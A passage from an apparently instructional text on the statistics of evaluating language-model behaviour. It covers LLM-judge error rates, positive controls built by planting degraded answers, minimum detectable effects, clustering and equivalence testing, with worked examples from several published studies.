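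Dividing the observed difference by the multiplier corrects the estimate, but the team must also divide the confidence interval by it. One possible result described earlier was a difference of zero, with an interval from −6.2 to +6.2 points. With a multiplier of 0.60, the interval for the true difference runs from −10.3 to +10.3. The result is therefore compatible with a loss of ten points, although it seemed to exclude a loss of more than about six. The interval would be even wider if it allowed for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

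Withholding the source from a judge can shrink the measured gap, as balanced accuracy figures from Kumar and colleagues show. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the multiplier is double the balanced accuracy, minus 1. Without the source, their three judges had multipliers of 0.13 to 0.17, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as less than 2. With the source, the multipliers were 0.55 to 0.59, and the same gap would appear as nearly 6.

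Some judges do much better on simpler decisions. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points each might contain. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge marked 10.4% of absent points as present and 0.1% of present points as absent. This gives a multiplier of about 0.90, so a true gap of 10 percentage points in the share of listed points present would appear as about 9.

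Zhu shows that a team without correct verdicts cannot estimate a judge's accuracy from the consistency of its scores. KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it could not distinguish this judge from one that never makes a mistake. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied.

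### When the judge errs more in one condition

The shrinkage formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both conditions. That assumption is doubtful in the team's case, because a judge may pass bad answers more often when they sound careful. For example, sensitivity might be 0.85 in both conditions, while specificity is 0.75 for ordinary answers and 0.55 for cautious ones.

| Specificity, without / with the instruction | Share that deserve to pass, without → with | Observed pass rate, without → with | Observed difference |
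|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.75 | 80% → 70% | 73% → 67% | −6 points |
| 0.75 / 0.55 | 80% → 70% | 73% → 73% | 0 |
| 0.75 / 0.55 | 80% → 80% | 73% → 77% | +4 points |

In the second row, the judge's leniency toward cautious answers hides the entire loss. Dividing by 0.60 doesn't recover it, because the measured difference is zero. In the last row, the same leniency produces a measured improvement where there is no real one. If the judge were too harsh on good answers that contain warnings, the instruction would look more harmful than it is. Judge leakage can cause unequal error rates, but so can features of the answers themselves, which blind scoring won't remove.

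To check the assumption, people who don't know which condition each answer came from have to grade a random sample from each condition, so that the team can calculate the judge's error rates separately. This takes a lot of grading, because only bad answers provide information about specificity. In a sample of 100 answers per condition, about 20 ordinary answers and 30 cautious ones would deserve to fail. The estimated gap in specificity would be 0.20 with a standard error of 0.13, so the team could easily miss it. Grading all 400 answers would reduce the standard error to about 0.09, but the team would then have human verdicts for the whole comparison and wouldn't need the judge's.

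A smaller sample can still show which criteria cause the most errors. In Zhu's study, 5 of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 mistakes. A team that finds a similar pattern could rewrite those criteria and have the judge score the same answers again.

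## Would the evaluation find an effect known to be present?

Estimating a judge's error rates takes hundreds of human grades and leaves the rest of the evaluation unchecked. The team can instead give the evaluation a difference that is certainly there and see whether it finds it. Researchers call this a positive control, and the practice comes from laboratory science. A technician who tests patients' samples for a virus also tests a sample that contains the virus. If that sample comes back negative, the chemicals or the machine have failed, and the technician can't trust any negative result from the same batch. (A same-condition repeat does the opposite job, because it shows what the evaluation reports when nothing has changed.)

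Clinical trials need the same safeguard when they compare a new drug with an established one. If patients do equally well on both, the drugs may be equally effective. But the trial would also give this result if neither drug had any effect, for example because the patients would have recovered anyway or did not take their pills. Such a trial must be able to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Guideline E10 of the International Council for Harmonisation (2000), which covers the choice of control groups, calls this ability assay sensitivity.

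The most direct way to demonstrate assay sensitivity is to add a group that takes a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effective drug, so equal results for the two drugs are informative. Without a placebo group, researchers have to argue that the established drug reliably beat placebo in earlier trials and that the new trial resembles them. This argument fails for some illnesses. Effective antidepressants often do no better than placebo even in well-run trials, so a trial that finds two antidepressants alike may provide little evidence about either. The team's evaluation has the same weakness, since nothing in it shows that a worse set of answers would have received worse scores.

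### Planting worse answers

The team can test the scoring first. It takes the 200 answers written without the instruction and generates a second set under the same condition, so the sets differ only by chance. It then makes some answers in the second set worse in the way it fears the instruction might. For example, it replaces a direct answer with "I don't know" even though the source gives the figure, or buries the key sentence among warnings. The team runs both sets through the judge prompt, parser and statistical test that produced the null result, without improving any of them first, because changing them would test a different evaluation.

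People who don't know which answers were altered should confirm that the altered ones are worse. Without this check, a judge that ignores the alterations may be right to do so. The team should also rewrite the other answers in the second set by the same method, without making them worse, because the judge might otherwise react to signs of rewriting instead of the loss of quality.

A single run at each size shows only whether the evaluation found the damage that time. To estimate how often it would, the team can worsen every answer that deserves to pass, about 160 of the 200, and have the judge score each altered version once. A program then draws 200 items at random, allowing repeats, and uses the altered scores for 5% of them. It runs the statistical test, records whether the difference is significant, and repeats these steps 1,000 times. The team can do the same for 10%, 25% and 50% without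 further judging.

The table shows roughly what to expect from two judges that both pass 85% of good answers. The better judge passes 25% of bad answers, as in the earlier example. The weaker judge passes 70% of them, so it is about as insensitive as the judges that Kumar and colleagues tested without a source. Chance alone changes 13 verdicts in 200.

| Share of answers made worse | Better judge: average fall in pass rate | Better judge: how often the test finds it | Weaker judge: average fall in pass rate | Weaker judge: how often the test finds it |
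|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 5% | 3 points | 28% | 0.75 points | 7% |
| 10% | 6 points | 68% | 1.5 points | 11% |
| 25% | 15 points | over 99% | 3.75 points | 30% |
| 50% | 30 points | over 99% | 7.5 points | 65% |

When the detection rate is plotted against the share of worse answers, the better judge's curve rises steeply and is nearly flat by 25%, while the weaker judge's curve is still climbing at 50%. With the better judge, a null result is strong evidence that the instruction did not spoil a quarter of the answers, but weak evidence that it did not spoil 5% of them. With the weaker judge, the evaluation would miss the effect about a third of the time even if the instruction spoiled half the answers. You can predict such curves with a power formula, using the number of items and the amount of noise, but only testing with planted answers will reveal a fault that the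 formula doesn't include.

Ten altered answers may be enough to check the team's own result. The better judge should change its verdict on about two-thirds of them, so the chance that it changes none is around 1 in 76,000. If all 200 verdicts still match, the scoring script is probably not reading the altered answers, perhaps because it opens the same file twice.

### Testing the whole chain

Planted answers test only the steps after the model replies. If an empty template field kept the instruction from reaching the model, or a script reused stored answers, the judge would still detect the planted flaws, and the team would trust its null result without good reason.

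To test the whole chain, the team needs a condition that it knows will change the scores. It could put a different instruction in the same template field, such as "Reply in one vague sentence and give no figures", collect 200 new answers and score them as before. If the pass rate falls, an instruction in that field can reach the model, change the answers and affect the scores. If it doesn't, even though the scoring detected the planted damage, the fault is probably in the prompts or the stored answers. The team can read some of the new answers to see whether the model followed the instruction.

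A successful test makes the original null result more credible, but it does not show that the cautionary instruction affected the model. A model may follow a blunt order to be vague but ignore a mild request to admit uncertainty, so the team still needs its manipulation check, which counts the answers that mention risks.

Sometimes researchers have no condition that they know will work. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, had none when they audited programs that design RNA molecules to fold into particular shapes. Their own program succeeded on 43 of 60 shapes according to the software predictor that guided it, but on only one when three predictors had to agree. They looked for designs that did better, because an audit that nothing passes looks the same as one that cannot recognize success. They compared designs for the shapes that their program and programs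 written by two language models had all solved by the original standard. A predictor that had guided none of the programs confirmed 29.3% of the language models' designs and 9.5% of their own.

This shows that the audit can distinguish between programs. It is weaker than a proper positive control, because nobody had established independently that the better designs fold correctly. The predictors also share some of their assumptions about the energy of RNA molecules, so they may make the same mistakes.

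### A judge that never invents a difference

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, the study mentioned earlier, is named after the signal a light sensor gives in darkness. For each of its 102 questions, the benchmark supplied a preferred answer and a rejected one of similar length. The judge compared the preferred answer with an exact copy, where the correct verdict was a tie, and with the rejected answer, where a tie counted as a failure.

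A judge passed if its results gave statistical evidence that it preferred one of two duplicates less than 5% of the time and chose the better answer at least 75% of the time. The researchers ran each judge with a neutral instruction and a stricter one. The table gives the results for three of the judges, including the lower confidence bound on how often each chose the better answer, which had to reach 75%.

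| Judge and instruction | Preferences between duplicates | Better answer chosen | Lower bound | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | Both |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | Duplicates only |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | Both |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | Duplicates only |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% | 85.3% | Better answer only |
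| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% | 82.4% | Both |

A judge that always declared a tie would pass the duplicate test perfectly but never identify the better of two different answers. Over 204 comparisons between different answers, the strict instruction raised Qwen2.5-32B's ties from 1 to 67 and reduced its wrong choices from 35 to 16. The two instructions look equally good on the duplicate test alone, but the strict one would produce many more findings of no difference.

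The other failures are less serious. Qwen3.6-35B missed the threshold by half a percentage point with the strict instruction, so it may still be useful, but this result doesn't establish that. With the neutral instruction, gpt-oss-120b preferred one duplicate in 2% of cases, but the data were compatible with a rate of up to 6%.

These results also depend on the benchmark's labels for which answer is better, and some of those labels may be debatable. In a second study, the researchers removed this doubt by having judges compare short computer programs. They ran every program on all the inputs for which its task was defined, so they knew that one program was correct and the other made at least one error. All three judges in that study passed both tests, and gpt-oss-120b never preferred a duplicate. Since the same judge behaved differently on the two kinds of material, the team should run its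 controls on its own questions instead of relying on a published result.

### How strong should the known effect be?

An evaluation can find a large effect and still miss a small one. In an earlier experiment, *Dark Current* measured this with a ladder of answers to ten tasks. Each step up the ladder met one more requirement of the task and kept all the previous ones, so the higher answer was always better. When the answers were five requirements apart, all three judges chose the better one every time. When they were one requirement apart, Qwen2.5-14B chose the better one 100% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 94%, and Llama-3.1-8B 61%. A control that used only the largest gap would not have revealed these errors on smaller differences.

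On the ladder, a strict instruction also reduced Qwen2.5-32B's success from 94% to 50% at a gap of one requirement, and the missed cases became ties.

The team should therefore include planted damage no more severe than the smallest loss it would care about. If it is worried about answers becoming slightly evasive, a test that replaces answers with nonsense would show only that the judge can recognize nonsense. The kind of damage matters too, because the judges described earlier noticed a strengthened quantifier about twice as often as a missing hedge.

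### When the control itself goes wrong

A control can fail because the evaluation is insensitive or because the supposedly known effect was never there. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a case of the latter in interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. The researchers studied features, which are patterns of activity that an algorithm finds inside a language model. They labeled each feature with a word that came next unusually often when the feature was active. Then they removed the feature's contribution and measured whether this hurt the model's prediction of that word more than its predictions of other words.

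The removal test supported the labels of 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of similar features tested on the same words. The rest might have had misleading labels, or the test might have missed their effects. As a positive control, the researchers removed directions in the model's activity that they calculated should strongly influence the prediction of a particular word. Removing such a direction should harm the prediction of that word more than predictions of other words.

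| Model and layer | Removal harmed the word less than others | Effects the test detected |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 19% | 55% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 93% | 7% |

At layer 8 of the larger model, the control's manipulation nearly always had the wrong sign, so the intended effect was rarely present. The 7% detection rate there is therefore almost uninformative about the test's sensitivity. The researchers used the control only for the smaller model, where the test detected 90% of the effects overall. That figure may overstate the test's sensitivity, because they used the same score to decide where the control was valid and to count detections.

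Even a valid control would not have proved that the unsupported features did nothing. In another test, the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, and 100 of the 222 features that had failed the removal test had the expected effect. They ran no matched comparison, so some of those effects may not be specific to the word. Still, the result suggests that many of the failures depended on how the researchers tested for an effect.

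The same paper describes a failed control that prevented a false conclusion. The researchers tested whether a tool that tracks changes in a model's line of thought on mathematics problems would give different output for ordinary and scrambled reasoning. Their positive control joined two independent solutions to the same problem, which created a restart for the tool to detect. They measured the probability that the tool would rank an altered case above an ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. This probability was between 0.52 and 0.59 for the scrambled reasoning and only 0.39 for the control.

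The researchers had run the tool with a 7-billion-parameter model because the 27-billion-parameter model used by the tool's developers did not fit on the researchers' hardware. The smaller model hardly ever reported a change of direction, so every kind of text scored near the minimum. Because of the control, the researchers called the audit inconclusive. Without it, they might have reported that the tool cannot recognize scrambled reasoning.

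A check for a known effect can also fail because the check itself is badly set up. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, analyzed recordings of brain activity from 31 people who listened to music. Before the main analysis, they checked for the brain's response to the start of a sound. The check failed because it covered only the first 300 milliseconds, while the response peaked at 452 milliseconds, and because it compared the response with periods that had a different level of noise. After they corrected both problems, the response was unmistakable. They note that their original rule would have made them discard a valid dataset.

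Revising a failed control is risky because researchers could keep changing it until it passes. Zhang and Yao disclosed their change and the reasons for it. They also withdrew their analysis of a separate collection of skin-conductance recordings, because none of the 94 participants passed both of the controls they had set in advance. The team should similarly check its planted answers by hand before it blames the judge, and keep a record of any control it revises.

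### A control that passes on average

An evaluation may detect a known effect in a whole set of data but miss it in most individual cases. Zhang and Yao measured this in 75 people who heard tones while researchers recorded their brain activity, pupil size and heart rate. Averaged over the group, all three responses were clear (p = 0.0002). The researchers then looked for them in each person separately.

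| Measurement | Found with 30 tones per person | Found with 240 tones per person | Tones needed to find it in 80% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | 53% | 72 of 75 people | 57 |
| Pupil size | 39% | 62 of 73 people | 109 |
| Heart rate | 23% | 47 of 75 people | 233 |

With 30 tones, a typical number of observations for one laboratory session, the heart-rate test missed the response in about three-quarters of people. Anyone who took the group result as proof that the test worked for individuals would have concluded that most people did not respond.

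Zhang and Yao nearly drew a false conclusion of this kind from their music recordings. They tested whether each listener's brain activity was related to the listener's ratings of the music. Only 9 of 248 tests were significant, fewer than the 12 expected by chance. They also ran a positive control on each of the 31 people, using the gradual drift of the recordings over a session. Removing the electrical traces of eye movements raised the number of people who passed from 26 to 29, but lowered the number of significant relationships with the ratings from 13 to 9. Noise was therefore a less likely explanation, because more sensitive measurements had not revealed the effect.

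Zhang and Yao's null result came from listeners who had each rated only about 30 pieces of music. To check what the analysis could detect, they simulated data with relationships of known strength and ran the same analysis on it. The analysis found a correlation of 0.40 in about 10% of simulated listeners, and would have needed 314 observations per person to find it in 80%. The positive control had passed because the drift was easier to detect than a moderate relationship with the ratings, so it did not show that the analysis could find such a relationship. Zhang and Yao therefore drew no conclusion about relationships weaker than about 0.5.

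The same limit applies to the team. The better judge in the earlier table nearly always detects the damage when a quarter of the answers are worse, but it changes a given damaged answer's grade from pass to fail only 64% of the time. The team can therefore use the control to support a claim about the average pass rate, but not a claim that the instruction left a particular medical answer unharmed.

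Averages can also hide poor performance on one category of questions. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* reports a further test on 485 questions, in which one judge passed both overall tests with the strict instruction and agreed with the benchmark in 80% of comparisons between different answers. On questions that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, it agreed in only 38%. If the team wants to report that the cautionary instruction had no effect on medical questions, it should plant damage in medical answers and check the detection rate for those alone.

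### A null result without a positive control

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, had two language models turn written theories into small programs. Each theory appeared either as connected prose or as labeled instructions. One main measure was how often a program was more similar to the other model's program for the same theory than to programs for different theories. Chance would give 0.5, and Panossian had set 0.80 as the level needed to support the labeled format. All the results were between 0.469 and 0.523.

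The study had three negative controls. One deliberately mismatched parts of the two models' programs to check that any advantage depended on the correct match. Such controls guard against a false positive, but they can't show that the measure would have recognized two matching programs. That would take a positive control, and the paper acknowledges that the study had none.

One possible control is to give both models the exact equations for each theory instead of a description in words, so that their programs should agree almost perfectly. A score near 1 would show that the measure can detect a match, and a score near 0.5 would show that it can't. The translation study described earlier had this kind of evidence, because its blind readers could tell the mixed passages from the consistent ones. Without such evidence, we can't tell whether the labeled format failed to make the programs more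 alike or the measure failed to detect the similarity. Panossian's preregistered wording for this outcome was that the data did not support the hypothesis, a weaker claim than saying the format makes no difference.

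## How small an effect could the evaluation detect?

A positive control tests an evaluation on effects of a few chosen sizes, while a power calculation estimates the smallest effect the evaluation would usually detect. Power is the probability that an evaluation detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists, so it depends on the effect size. With 200 items and a standard error of 3.2 points, the team would have 88% power for a loss of 10 points but only 24% for a loss of 4.

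The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. A result is significant when the average paired difference lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the team repeated its study many times, the averages would scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them would exceed a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For that point to reach the threshold, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

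minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(variance of the paired differences / number of items)

With a standard error of 3.2 points, the smallest effect the evaluation could reliably detect is about 9 points. Smaller effects can still reach significance, but less reliably. If the true effect were 6.3 points, or 1.96 standard errors, the team would detect it about half the time.

### More answers or more items?

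Miller separates the variance into variation between items and variation between answers to the same item. In the notation used here, his formula is

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ₀²/K + σ₁²/K) / n)

where n is the number of items and K the number of answers per item in each condition. The random variation between answers is σ₀² without the instruction and σ₁² with it. The remaining term, ω², is the variance of the instruction's true effect from item to item, which the earlier calculation estimated as V.

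His example has 198 items that a model can get right or wrong, with chances of success that range evenly from 0 to 1. For a chance p, the variance of one answer is p(1 − p), which averages 1/6 over that range. Miller sets ω² to 1/9. With one answer per item, the variance is 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 4/9, and he reports a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points. With ten answers, it is 1/9 + 1/60 + 1/60 = 13/90, and the figure falls to 7.5 points. (Both results are 0.1 higher with conventional rounding, as in the table.)

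| Answers per item and condition | Minimum detectable effect, ω² = 1/9 | Minimum detectable effect, ω² = 1/12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 points | 12.9 points |
| 2 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | 6.6 | 5.7 |

The last column uses ω² = 1/12 because Miller's value of 1/9 seems to be a mistake. He assumes that the items' chances of success have a variance of 1/12 in each condition and a correlation of 0.5 between conditions. With those values, his formula gives ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. The correction lowers every figure slightly and doesn't change the pattern.

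Collecting more answers per question cannot remove ω² because it only makes the estimated effect on the same questions more precise. If an instruction helps some questions and harms others, the average effect depends on which questions the team chose. This matters only if the team wants to generalize to similar questions. For a claim about these 198 questions alone, ω² would drop out of the formula, and the team could make the minimum detectable effect as small as it liked by collecting enough answers.

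Adding items reduces every part of the variance. If Miller's imaginary researcher used the same tenfold increase for 1,980 items with one answer each, the minimum detectable effect would be 4.2 points instead of 7.6. But writing good items usually costs more than generating answers, so going from one answer per item to four can still be a sensible first step.

The formula can also be solved for the number of items needed to detect a chosen effect. Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 items, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. That calculation assumes no variation between answers to the same item. With his figures for one sampled answer per item, the number rises to almost 3,900.

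If a model answers a multiple-choice question in its first token, a team can use the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the variation between answers without repeated sampling. Setting the temperature to zero also removes this variation, but Miller advises against it unless researchers want to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. With one sampled answer per question, the variance is 1/12 between questions plus 1/6 between answers, or 1/4 in total. At temperature zero, every chance becomes 0 or 1, so the full 1/4 is between questions and sampling more answers per question cannot reduce it.

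### Only discordant pairs carry information

With pass or fail scores, pairs with matching verdicts have a difference of zero, so only discordant pairs, which pass under one condition and fail under the other, can move the average. Their differences are 1 or −1, and both square to 1, so the variance of the differences equals the share of discordant pairs minus the square of the average difference. When the average is small, its square hardly matters, which leaves

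minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(discordant share / number of items)

With 200 items and 10% discordant pairs, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × √(0.10/200) = 0.063, or about 6.3 percentage points. An effect of that size would split the 20 discordant pairs about 16 to 4.

| Discordant share | 200 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 points | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
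| 20% | 8.9 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 12.5 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

The usual significance test for these data, McNemar's test, ignores the matching pairs. The exact version calculates how often a fair coin would split the discordant pairs at least as unevenly as the data did. With 20 discordant pairs, a split of 15 to 5 is significant (p = 0.04), but a split of 14 to 6 is not (p = 0.12). With five or fewer, no result can be significant, because even a split of 5 to 0 gives p = 0.06.

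The team needs to estimate the discordant share before it runs the comparison, and can start from a same-condition repeat. The 13 mismatches in the earlier example give a minimum detectable effect of about 5 points. The real comparison will probably have more discordant pairs, because any verdicts the instruction changes add to those that change by chance. Planning for a discordant share of 10% or 20% is safer.

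A low discordant share makes the minimum detectable effect look small, but the share may be low because the items are too easy for any verdict to change. The formula also calculates the effect on recorded scores, so with the judge multiplier of 0.60 from the earlier example, 6.3 points in the recorded pass rate correspond to 10.4 points in the share of answers that deserve to pass.

### How many independent items are there?

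These formulas assume that each item provides separate information. Suppose the team's 200 questions come from 40 templates, such as "Is it safe to take drug A with drug B?", each filled in five ways. An instruction that spoils one version will often spoil the others. Statisticians measure the cost with the design effect, the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the average:

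design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of variants per template and r is the correlation between paired differences within a template. With five variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 200 questions therefore give as much information as 200/3, or about 67, independent questions. At a discordant share of 10%, the minimum detectable effect rises from 6.3 points to 10.8.

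Adding variants of the existing templates soon stops helping. With this correlation, even a thousand variants of each would be equivalent to fewer than 80 independent items in total. Adding 40 new templates with five variants each would double the effective number of items from 67 to 133.

To analyze such data, the team can calculate a clustered standard error. They subtract the overall average from every paired difference, add up the results within each template, and square each template's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of items. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models' scores on existing benchmarks. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same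 mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Differences between two conditions may cluster less than scores do, because subtraction removes the shared difficulty of a passage.

Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, Lamberti (2026) asked seven models to correct R scripts, giving them the requested changes either as a plain list or as comments attached to the relevant lines of code. Each model attempted 36 tasks 13 times per condition, which gave 468 pairs per model. That is far more than the 55 pairs that a pilot-based calculation had suggested would be enough for one outcome, but the 468 pairs are clustered within only 36 tasks.

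That calculation treated every pair as independent. For one model's correctness, the correlation within tasks was 0.95, so the design effect was 12.4 and the 468 pairs held only as much information as about 38 independent pairs. For the number of tokens Claude Sonnet wrote, they held as much as about 45. Lamberti therefore averaged the 13 runs of each task and analyzed 36 differences per model. The minimum detectable effect on correctness ranged from about 3 to 21 points where he could calculate it. He notes that more tasks would have lowered it, but more runs of each task would not.

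Some follow-up comparisons had 18 tasks and only three new runs per task. In one of them, changing only the wording of the feedback raised a model's share of correct runs by 27.6 points. This was below the minimum detectable effect of 34.9 points, and Lamberti concludes that the data can neither establish an effect of this size nor rule it out. He also divided the tasks by file size into groups of six. Even if all six tasks in a group changed in the same direction, the p-value could not fall below 0.03, or below 0.19 after correction for testing six groups.

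Lamberti's experiment also shows why adequate power does not make a null result trustworthy. In the original runs, the software that served the five local models kept only about 4,000 tokens of each prompt. On the longest files, it dropped the instructions and most of the script. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the comments seemed to raise the share of correct runs by only 6.0 points, far from a significant difference. When Lamberti reran the affected tasks with complete prompts, the gain was 30.6 points. This was well above the roughly 19 points that the design could reliably detect for this model with complete prompts, yet the original runs had missed it.

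### What published comparisons could detect

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested a program that monitors the results an AI agent gets from its tools. When a result looks wrong, the program adds a warning and a list of other tools to try. In one control comparison, agents completed 43 of 114 tasks after a generic warning and 40 after a warning that named the fault. Other controls varied the timing of the warning or added the program where no tool had failed. The researchers estimated by simulation that the minimum detectable effect was 17 to 19 points for the controls with 114 pairs and about 23 points for one with 50 pairs. They therefore warn against reading these null results as evidence that the conditions are equivalent.

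The approximation for discordant pairs gives nearly the same answer for the smaller control. Agents completed 35 of the 50 tasks in each condition, including nine completed only with the warning and nine completed only without it. The discordant share is therefore 18/50, or 0.36, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(0.36/50), or 24 percentage points.

In the control without tool failures, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks in each condition, and the outcome differed between conditions on only ten tasks. A calculation that accounts for this pairing puts the smallest reliably detectable effect at about 8 percentage points, instead of the published 17. The published confidence interval, −5.3 to +5.3 points, also fits a figure near 8. Ignoring the pairing gives almost 18 points, so the simulations may have treated the two results for each task as unrelated. If so, this control could detect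 smaller effects than the researchers claimed, although it still could not reliably detect an effect of five points.

In the same study, adding the list of other tools to the warning raised completion by 11.4 points over 114 pairs (p = 0.028), a significant effect smaller than the published minimum detectable size. This doesn't contradict the published minimum, because the study would often, but not always, miss an effect that small.

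Small samples also make estimates unstable. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared ways of choosing which frames a model sees before it answers questions about a long video. Such studies often report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions, but Lin calculates that the smallest gain 200 questions can reliably detect is 8.3 to 10.4 points. One method that also supplied a transcript appeared to gain 6.5 points on the 200 development questions but 1.7 points on the full set of 900. When Lin drew random sets of 200 from the full results, the measured effect had the opposite sign from the full result in 35.8% of draws.

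Minimum detectable effects can differ greatly between benchmarks. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculated the average minimum detectable effect for comparisons between nine models on each of 35 medical benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages ranged from 0.007 for a task about summarizing medical conversations to 0.092 for detecting racial bias in answers. A gap of 0.05 on the racial bias benchmark would therefore often go undetected. These averages cannot show that the differences found between models are significant, although the researchers present them as support for that claim. Each difference needs its own test.

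Human evaluation can also miss small differences. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) studied 4,004 comparisons of machine translation systems at Microsoft, in which people rated translations from 0 to 100. They sorted the comparisons by the size of the difference between systems and found the difference above which at least 95% were statistically significant. For English to French, this threshold was 3.8 points, while the median difference was 1.2. The median was below the threshold in nine of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons.

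Wei and colleagues estimate that researchers would need at least twice as many ratings for half of past comparisons to reach significance reliably. They found that statistical methods that reduce noise usually helped only about as much as collecting 20% more ratings. Stopping early when the answer is already clear saved up to 27% at three times the existing budget, but researchers have to plan the number of interim tests in advance. If the team instead checks its p-value after every batch and keeps adding questions until the result is significant, it will find false differences more than 5% of the time.

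### Power for the observed effect

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study had to detect the effect they observed. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) call using such calculations to interpret results "fundamentally flawed". The calculation adds no information to the p-value. If z is the observed difference divided by its standard error, the observed power is the probability that a new result, centered on z, will fall above 1.96 or below -1.96. The p-value also depends only on z, so each p-value corresponds to exactly one observed power.

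| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 50% |

This table does not include the number of items. A measured difference of exactly zero has an observed power of 5% whether it comes from 200 items or 20,000. Every non-significant result has an observed power below about 50%, so a researcher who reports that a null result had "low power" in this sense is only repeating that it was not significant.

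Among non-significant results, those with p-values just above 0.05 have the highest observed power, yet they also provide the most evidence of an effect. High observed power is therefore not strong support for the absence of an effect, although Colegrave and Ruxton (2003) describe this belief as common. They recommend using confidence intervals instead.

Comparing an observed difference with the minimum detectable effect is also circular when both use the same standard error. The difference exceeds the minimum only when it is more than 2.8 standard errors from zero or, equivalently, when p is below about 0.005. Lamberti makes this point about his own figures, which he uses to describe what his inconclusive comparisons could have detected.

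A power calculation is informative when the effect size is chosen without using the observed difference. *Guidelines for effective sample size determination* (Lenth, 2001) gives the example of a blood-pressure experiment whose goals require it to detect a reduction of 15 millimeters of mercury. Similarly, the team might decide that a loss of 5 points would make its instruction unacceptable. Suppose the results then contain 20 discordant pairs in each direction, so the observed difference is zero. The standard error is 3.2 points, which gives the evaluation about a 35% chance of detecting a 5-point loss. For 80% power, the team would need about 630 items.

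The team can legitimately make this calculation after collecting the data. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites earlier warnings against extending the criticism of observed power to every power calculation made after data collection, and objects to assuming that a calculation is sound because it was made in advance. Lamberti made his pilot calculation before his main experiment, but got it wrong because he didn't account for the similarity between runs of the same task.

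Once the results are available, the confidence interval is usually more useful than either kind of power. For the 20-and-20 split, it runs from −6.2 to +6.2 points, while the minimum detectable effect is 8.9 points. The interval's limits are smaller because it covers the effects compatible with this result, whereas the minimum detectable effect includes a margin for chance variation that could hide a real effect in a future study.

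### When no pairs are discordant

None of these formulas works for the team's actual result, because the estimated variance is zero. They give a minimum detectable effect of zero, which would mean the evaluation could detect any effect, however small. Lamberti had the same problem with Claude Opus, which completed every task correctly in every run of his main experiment, so he wrote "ceiling" in his table instead of a number.

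The approximation becomes unreliable before the number of discordant pairs reaches zero. With one discordant pair in 200, it gives a minimum detectable effect of 1.4 points, but McNemar's exact test cannot reach significance with fewer than six discordant pairs. A net change of fewer than six items, or 3 points, could therefore never be significant in this evaluation.

The team could instead estimate the share of discordant items by repeating a run under the same condition. If the repeat also has no discordant items, the team has no estimate of the variance and needs to limit the possible effect using only the number of items.

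## What would show that the difference is close to zero?

A significance test starts from the assumption that the conditions do not differ, so an evaluation with too few items fails to reject that assumption. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter. The team needs good data to reject it, so a small or noisy evaluation will usually fail to show that the difference is close to zero.

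The team first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. Suppose it chooses 5 percentage points. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of 5 points or more and one to rule out a gain of 5 points or more. If d is the observed difference, SE its standard error and m the margin, the two test statistics are

(d + m) / SE for the loss, and (m − d) / SE for the gain

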